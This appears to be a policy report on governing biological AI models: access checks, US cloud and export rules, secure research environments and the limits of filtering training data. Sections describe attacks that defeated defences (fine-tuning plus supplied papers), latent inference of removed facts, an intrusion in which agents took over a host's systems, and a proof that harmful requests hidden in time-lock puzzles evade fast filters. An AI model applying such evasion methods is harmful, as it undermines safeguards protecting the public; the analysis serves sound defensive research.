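1. A research institution confirms a scientist's identity and purpose and vouches for them. The host decides which institutions it trusts and rejects anyone on government exclusion lists, such as sanctions lists.
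2. The host compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A person reviews any match that the scientist's stated purpose doesn't explain.
3. The host watches each scientist's use over time for patterns that don't fit the stated purpose.

For example, someone who designs influenza vaccines will produce sequences that resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that this fits the project and let the work continue. The reviewer would investigate more closely if the same sequences came from someone who claimed to study mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells.

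#### Who does the work and who pays

Under NTI's framework, the developer or a hosting platform checks each user directly. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that a small laboratory may struggle to maintain even a simple registration process as staff come and go, and that hosting a model means paying for computing and legal work, so they want funders to subsidise shared platforms. In the KYC proposal, universities and companies do most of the checking. These institutions already know their own staff, but a university has an interest in approving its scientists' projects and can't see what those scientists later ask the model.

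Feldman and colleagues describe the burden on scientists as minimal, because a single request to an employer is little compared with the approvals laboratory work already needs, but they offer no measurements. Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them, and Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside institutions to use the most powerful tools alone. Carter and Butchello worry more about whom such rules exclude. Their interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries. One interviewee wanted a person to judge each case instead of an automatic check.

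The punishments in the KYC proposal also need more thought. Hosts would share a list of people and institutions that had lost access, so that an offender couldn't move to another platform. If a university repeatedly vouched for people who caused trouble, all its scientists could lose access. The paper leaves appeals and deadlines to each host, which is a serious gap because one host's mistake could shut a scientist out of every platform that uses the list. Both proposals also raise privacy concerns. One of NTI's interviewees said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves if they feared that their research interests could bring funding cuts or intimidation.

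Academic incentives give developers another reason to avoid such systems. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, notes that promotion committees reward open code and open models, and took years to value even those. A scientist who runs a restricted service takes on years of maintenance for little credit. NTI's framework would also restrict models that are now open. A model like Evo 2, which anyone can download, might well be at level 2 or above.

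### Rules in force and rules proposed

American law is stricter about who rents advanced chips than about what customers train on them. The following measures come closest to the subject.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024, not final | Providers would verify customers and report some AI training |
| Export rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed to supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries |
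| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026, not law | Would give the Commerce Department clear power over remote access |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Providers could report suspected misuse voluntarily |
| NIH limits on human genetic data | In force since April 2025 | Institutions in six countries lose access to restricted databases |
| Justice Department rule on sensitive data | In force since April 2025 | Limits transfers of Americans' genomic data to the same countries |

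#### Customer identity

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal comes closest to a general know-your-customer duty for cloud providers. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), a press release from the department's export-control bureau, presents it as a measure against malicious foreign cyber activity. According to Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024), providers and their foreign resellers would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and network addresses. They would not have to verify most accounts belonging to Americans.

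Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A small protein model trained on dangerous viruses would probably not trigger a report, and neither duty would apply to American customers. The Record reports that cloud companies vehemently opposed customer identification because of its cost and because sophisticated attackers could use fake identities. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted.

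#### Export controls on computing

For years BIS told companies that providing computing power was not itself an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this seemed to let Chinese companies legally rent the most advanced AI chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, even though export controls kept them from buying the same chips.

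The November 2026 rule is meant to end this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also applies to companies based elsewhere if their parent company is in one of these places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, citing TechCrunch. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers rented computing used to train models for such companies.

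Some KYC checks are therefore already required by law, at least indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead. The centre's operator needs authorisation if it later rents installed chips to restricted companies above the threshold. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer's own checks against unauthorised remote access.

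The new rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it, since the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the Senate has not passed it. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the Cloud Security Act would only let providers report suspicions.

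These controls were designed for very large AI systems, so they do little to limit the misuse of biological data. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 processor-hours to train. If the chips were comparable, 750 of them could train one in 21 hours, and a customer who rented only 100 could do so in under a week without coming near the threshold. The rule also removed an export control on the parameters of advanced AI models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, although the government had never enforced that control.

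#### Genomic data

The rules on genomic data protect people's data rather than protecting the public from pathogens. In April 2025, the NIH stopped institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using its restricted databases of human data. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month limits the data Americans may give those countries, or companies and people tied to them. The rule applies to human genomic datasets covering more than 100 Americans, but excludes any pathogen data mixed in with the human data.

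A laboratory could therefore break the law by sharing 200 patients' genomes with the wrong partner, but neither rule would stop it from publishing measurements of how the virus in those patients spreads. Some hosts of pathogen data set their own conditions. Carter and Butchello cite GISAID, a major database of influenza and other virus genomes, which requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. These requirements match NTI's level 2 checks, but they are part of a contract between the user and the host and place no duty on the cloud provider.

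### Where control runs out

A cloud provider cannot control data that is already public, though it could try to recognise copies of restricted datasets when customers upload them, much as image hosts recognise known abuse images. Exact hashes would miss an edited copy, and a customer could defeat any scan by encrypting the files first. For this reason, the BDL proposal covers only new data, and its success depends on scientists placing a dataset under control before anyone shares it.

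Cloud controls do not cover privately owned hardware, which can be powerful enough to adapt a small model. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning a model on dual-use papers took about 17 hours on two processors. A small company or university group could own that many and run the job without a cloud provider seeing it. Checks on computing can slow the training of a very large model, but protection against adapting a small one has to come almost entirely from keeping the data out of reach.

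Restrictions are also hard to apply to providers abroad. The United States can regulate a data centre in Malaysia because the centre needs American-controlled chips, but a foreign laboratory can publish its own measurements without anything the United States controls. If one country restricts such data and another posts it openly, scientists and criminals will both use the open copy. A voluntary know-your-customer (KYC) system has a milder version of this problem, since customers can move to a host that asks fewer questions.

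#### Stolen accounts and insiders

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is a documented case of what an intruder can do with stolen credentials on an ordinary data platform. A TRE would have made it harder to copy private data, because an intruder with one user's login could read the data for that user's project but would still have to get files past the output check. Hardware keys would make the login harder to steal. Neither control would help much if the intruder took over the host's administrative systems, as the agents did in July.

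An approved user who turns malicious is the most difficult case. They pass the identity check, have a real project and know what normal work looks like. They could photograph a screen, though copying a large dataset that way would be very slow. They could also learn what they need from the model over many months without producing a suspicious result. Feldman and colleagues concede that their monitoring may not detect slow, careful misuse, and that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. They expect KYC to work best against people acting alone, who would have to persuade an institution to back them.

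#### Too few secure environments

Researchers mostly use existing TREs to run statistics on health records. Bloomfield and colleagues say that large training runs may need special clusters or a partnership with one of the biggest cloud companies, which would be expensive. A restriction that makes a vaccine laboratory wait a year for a place does harm, regardless of what it prevents.

How serious this is depends on the kind of training. Training a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* from scratch would take 15,600 processor-hours, which is 81 days on eight processors or about ten days on 64. Fine-tuning one would take a few hours on eight. Many projects with restricted measurements would probably need only fine-tuning, since the data is scarce and a scientist can start from a protein model already trained on public sequences. A modest secure cluster could serve quite a few of these projects,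 so a host could start with one instead of waiting for a facility large enough to train the biggest models.

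## What checking data for dangerous knowledge cannot show

A developer who has filtered a dataset for hazardous biology might want to make three claims about the result:

- The dataset contains no documents that the filter flags.
- The model trained on it lacks the dangerous knowledge.
- A user of the model cannot get a harmful result from it.

It is harder to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than to show that its training data was filtered, because a model can still learn from filtered data what the developer meant to remove. It is harder still to show that the model cannot get that knowledge later, because the model can read about it in a document that a user supplies.

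### What the filter leaves behind

Once a filter has deleted every document it flagged, the dataset contains no flagged documents, even if the filter is bad. The developer still has to find out what the filter missed. Reading a random sample helps only a little. If reviewers read 3,000 of the remaining documents and find nothing hazardous, up to about 0.1% of the dataset could still be hazardous. In a pool the size of Olmo's, that is 9.7 million documents.

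Rathi and Radford mention that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. Nobody reads a large corpus in full, so it is hard to tell whether a model inferred this knowledge or learned it from a passage that people overlooked.

### Inferring what no document states

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues consider a developer who deletes every statement of a hazardous fact but leaves evidence for it elsewhere, perhaps in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. They use harmless facts to test whether a model can infer the missing fact from such evidence.

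In one experiment, researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction between that city and a known one. One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known city. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. Together, the statements identify the city, though none names it. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not simply match memorised figures.

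When asked which city a code name stood for, the trained model answered correctly 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. On questions about local food, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The model had seen no such questions during fine-tuning and did not write out any reasoning.

The other four tasks involved coins, mathematical functions, mixtures of functions and hidden variables. In the coin task, the model trained on individual flips and had to work out how often each coin landed heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could use the probabilities a GPT-3.5 model assigned to tell which of the two coins it had trained on. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave both models.

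GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt, without letting it write out its reasoning, than when they trained it on the documents. So if a model shown some of the documents can't say what follows from them, a red team still can't rule out that a model trained on them would infer it.

Treutlein and colleagues found that models performed unreliably, especially on complicated functions, and thought models of that time were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. Their datasets also consisted almost entirely of relevant evidence, which in a pretraining corpus would be scattered among billions of other documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a related finding that models can describe a behaviour they learned from examples even when no example described it.

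#### Tests on stronger models

Later studies have mostly tested the simpler ability to combine facts that a model already knows separately. For example, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports similar tests on DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. In one version, the models had to recall every fact from memory. In another, the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with irrelevant ones.

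| Test | Two facts | Longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, Gemini 3 Pro, from memory | 60% | 34% with three |
| Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4, from memory | 31% | 7% with three |
| *ImplicitHop*, three models, from memory | 37–64% | At most 12% with four or more |
| *ImplicitHop*, three models, facts in the prompt | At least 94% | At least 94% with three |

Models are thus much worse at combining facts from memory than facts in the prompt. A possible reason, cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that a model often retrieves the intermediate answer, such as Tesla's age, but its later layers fail to use it.

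This is only partly reassuring, because many current models do write out their reasoning. Once a model writes down an intermediate answer, it can read that answer as part of its text, so the next step is more like the version with facts in the prompt. A company that hosts the model can at least monitor this text, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model on a private computer.

An attacker may also need to add only one missing fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. A filtered model fine-tuned on a missing fact might therefore combine it with the ordinary science that the filter left in.

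Ignorance in small models after filtering is weak evidence that a much larger model could not reconstruct the missing knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, that could barely combine two facts even when the prompt stated both. The best scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The *Deep Ignorance* models, which lacked the filtered knowledge, were smaller, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained on about half a trillion tokens.

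#### Whether this applies to biology

None of these experiments tested hazardous biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. It is also unknown how much data this would take, how good the data would have to be, and how the answer changes with scale.

A model can infer a fact only if the remaining documents contain enough evidence for it. Three distances are enough to locate a city, but many facts in biology cannot be deduced this way. If Bloomfield and colleagues are right that someone has to measure how a virus spreads, a model would have difficulty inferring an unpublished measurement however well it reasoned. Methods may be easier to reconstruct, because they often follow from general principles in textbooks that no developer would want to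 remove. The National Academies doubt that anyone can identify in advance which data leads to a given prediction, and that doubt applies here too.

In 2024, NTI asked whether removing pathogen data would stop a biological foundation model from recreating pathogenic functions in its designs. Evo 2's failure to produce proteins from human viruses suggests that removing the data can prevent this, at least for one model. The other exclusion experiments measured predictions, and a model that predicts mutations badly might still occasionally produce a working design.

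A red team could study the problem with harmless biology. Experts would choose facts that follow from other published results. The team would then train three small models: one on all the data, one without the documents that state those facts, and one without the supporting results either. If the second model could state the facts and the third could not, the second had probably inferred them. The models would have to be large enough to make such inferences, which adds to the expense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, slow and error-prone.

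### What a proxy test measures

To show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, a developer has to test it, and most published tests use proxy knowledge. WMDP-Bio has another weakness as a test of the *Deep Ignorance* filter, because its questions come from the same collection of papers as the filter's blocklist. A low score is good evidence that the filter removed what those papers contain. But if the papers omit a dangerous subject, the filter may miss it, and the test won't reveal the mistake.

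The team fine-tuned some models on 80,000 documents that the filter had removed from the midtraining data, choosing those that the classifier had scored as most hazardous. They fine-tuned others on the same number of tokens from the dual-use papers, which raised WMDP-Bio scores more. The team took this as evidence that their main attack, which used the papers, was demanding. It may also mean that WMDP-Bio measures familiarity with those papers more than knowledge of hazardous biology in general.

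The test can overstate danger because some questions concern history or widely used laboratory tools, and because a model can guess some answers from their wording. It can also understate danger because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, causing harm may require abilities the test does not cover, such as interpreting images and using other software. A person would also need practical laboratory skill, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether a model could teach that.

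Even when a task requires only facts, danger is not proportional to the score. Suppose a task requires ten facts, and a model has an independent 60% chance of giving each one correctly. It will give all ten correctly about 0.6% of the time. If filtering halves the chance for each fact to 30%, that falls to about 0.0006%, roughly a thousandth of the original rate. But a user who can look up the missing facts doesn't need all ten from the model, so for that user the filter may mean only a few extra searches.

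### Knowledge and tendencies

A biology test also can't show how a model tends to behave. Some attacks worked better after the two groups removed toxic text from pretraining data. The groups thought this was because a model may need to understand harmful behaviour before it can learn to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explanation applies to tendencies but not to precise scientific knowledge.

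The distinction is plausible, because deleting the worst forums still leaves plenty of insults for a model to learn from in novels, film reviews and arguments about football. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

The Singapore Consensus nevertheless cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The two findings are compatible because developers can add or label data as well as delete it. Rathi and Radford mention earlier work that marked toxic text with special tokens during training. A developer could reasonably keep insults in a dataset and label them as insults, but labeling a dangerous protocol would not make it safe for a model to learn.

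Computer security is harder to classify because, although it involves precise knowledge, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes offensive and defensive knowledge as closely intertwined and leaves open whether filtering can limit the first without damaging the second. Success in removing dual-use biology is therefore weak evidence that a similar filter would work for hacking.

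### When a user supplies the missing text

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it when someone provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the dual-use papers. Each question should be one that an expert can answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert finds hard without it and trivial with it. The team gave each model the questions first alone and then with the relevant abstracts.

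The filtered models did well once they had the abstracts, but models with circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers even when they were given the answer. Every defence the team tested failed when an attacker combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage, probably because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the passage replaces the information the filter removed.

The questions were deliberately easy for anyone who had the abstract, so the test measured reading comprehension. It does not show that these small models could combine several papers into a workable plan. A more capable model could probably do more with the same papers, and filtering is meant to leave its general reasoning intact.

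#### Models that search the web

Much of the hazardous material in a pretraining dataset came from public web pages. Deleting the developer's copy leaves the original online, where a model with a search tool can find it. Filtering therefore offers little protection against information that a search can easily find. It is more useful when the information is hard to find or no longer online, or when the model has no web access.

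The objection that a person could find and read the same page on the web without a model is a good one when that person is an expert. A non-expert might not know what to search for or understand the result, and a model could choose among hundreds of papers, explain the terms and answer follow-up questions. The objection gets weaker as models get better at this.

NTI asked whether developers could stop models from collecting certain kinds of data after training. A company that hosts a model can do some of this by blocking particular sites, logging searches, and running its dataset classifier on each page before the model reads it. Classifying a few pages at a time takes little computing power, but false alarms would sometimes keep a student from reading a harmless article. With an open-weight model, the user chooses the search tool and can leave out all these controls.

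### Theory about the limits of filters

Companies that host models also check users' requests and the models' answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such filters cannot work for every possible model. Their main theorem concerns filters for requests, and it makes three assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
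- Ordinary requests vary so much that random-looking choices of words do not arouse suspicion.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long computation.

Under these assumptions, an attacker could encode a harmful request as a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the harmful request, but the filter does not.

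Solving the puzzle in the proof means finding the remainder when r raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by n, the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. Someone who knows the primes can first replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p is 7, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10, the slow method takes ten squarings. The shortcut is to divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The answer is then 2⁴, or 16, which the ten squarings also give. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t.

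The researchers prove that even a filter with considerably more computing time can fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key. They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, but it depends on a specially chosen model and definition of harm.

None of these theorems covers filters for training data. The model in the main proof also has a built-in procedure for finding and solving the puzzle. Ball and colleagues concede that this model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that apparently artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Extending the result to data would require showing that a document can look harmless to every fast filter and still teach a model something dangerous during ordinary training. The model would first have to learn how to decode the document.

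The theorems therefore do not show whether a blocklist and a classifier can remove dual-use virology from a dataset. They do affect the claim that a user cannot obtain a harmful result, because a developer cannot assume that a working filter for requests or answers exists for every model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe by themselves, which is, if anything, a reason to also change what the model learns.

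### Checking the filter without spreading the hazard

Outsiders need details to verify a developer's claims, but those details can be hazardous. A blocklist shows which terms experts consider important, and a classifier that finds dangerous documents for deletion can also find them for someone who wants to read them. A detailed test with an answer key could serve as a study guide.

*RepSelect* (2026), which presents a method for removing knowledge from trained models, acknowledges this risk. The paper relied on existing public benchmarks, including WMDP, and collected no new harmful text. This was a responsible choice, but if most researchers make it, they will depend on the same few tests and miss the same subjects.

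Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders who know only that a company filtered its data can't tell whether it filtered carefully or made a token effort.

Developers can publish a filter's recall and precision without revealing any of its terms. These figures would be more useful if developers also reported separate results for each language and type of document, margins of error, and who labelled the test documents.

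Independent, vetted reviewers should check those figures. They could examine the blocklist, the classifier and samples of removed and retained documents in a secure environment, then publish their conclusions and any disagreements. NTI asks who counts as a legitimate user of restricted data, who decides, and how anyone can verify the controls. The same questions apply to the reviewers. A developer should not choose them alone, and they should include scientists who would notice if the filter removed too much useful biology.

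The reviewers could also keep a test private, run it on the model themselves and give the developer only the overall score. They would have to limit the number of attempts, because a developer who saw enough scores could gradually fit the filter to the test.

To prove that nobody changed the blocklist after the review, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of it before training. The developer should hash the whole list together with a long random number that only the reviewers receive. If the developer published a separate hash for each term, anyone could hash likely terms and see which ones matched.

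A developer can make its filtering method public by building a similar filter for a harmless subject and releasing everything, including the removed documents, so that anyone can look for mistakes in the process. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, which shows that such a trial is feasible. However, the harmless subject should be as narrow and as closely tied to useful science as the hazardous one, or the trial will make filtering look easier than it is.
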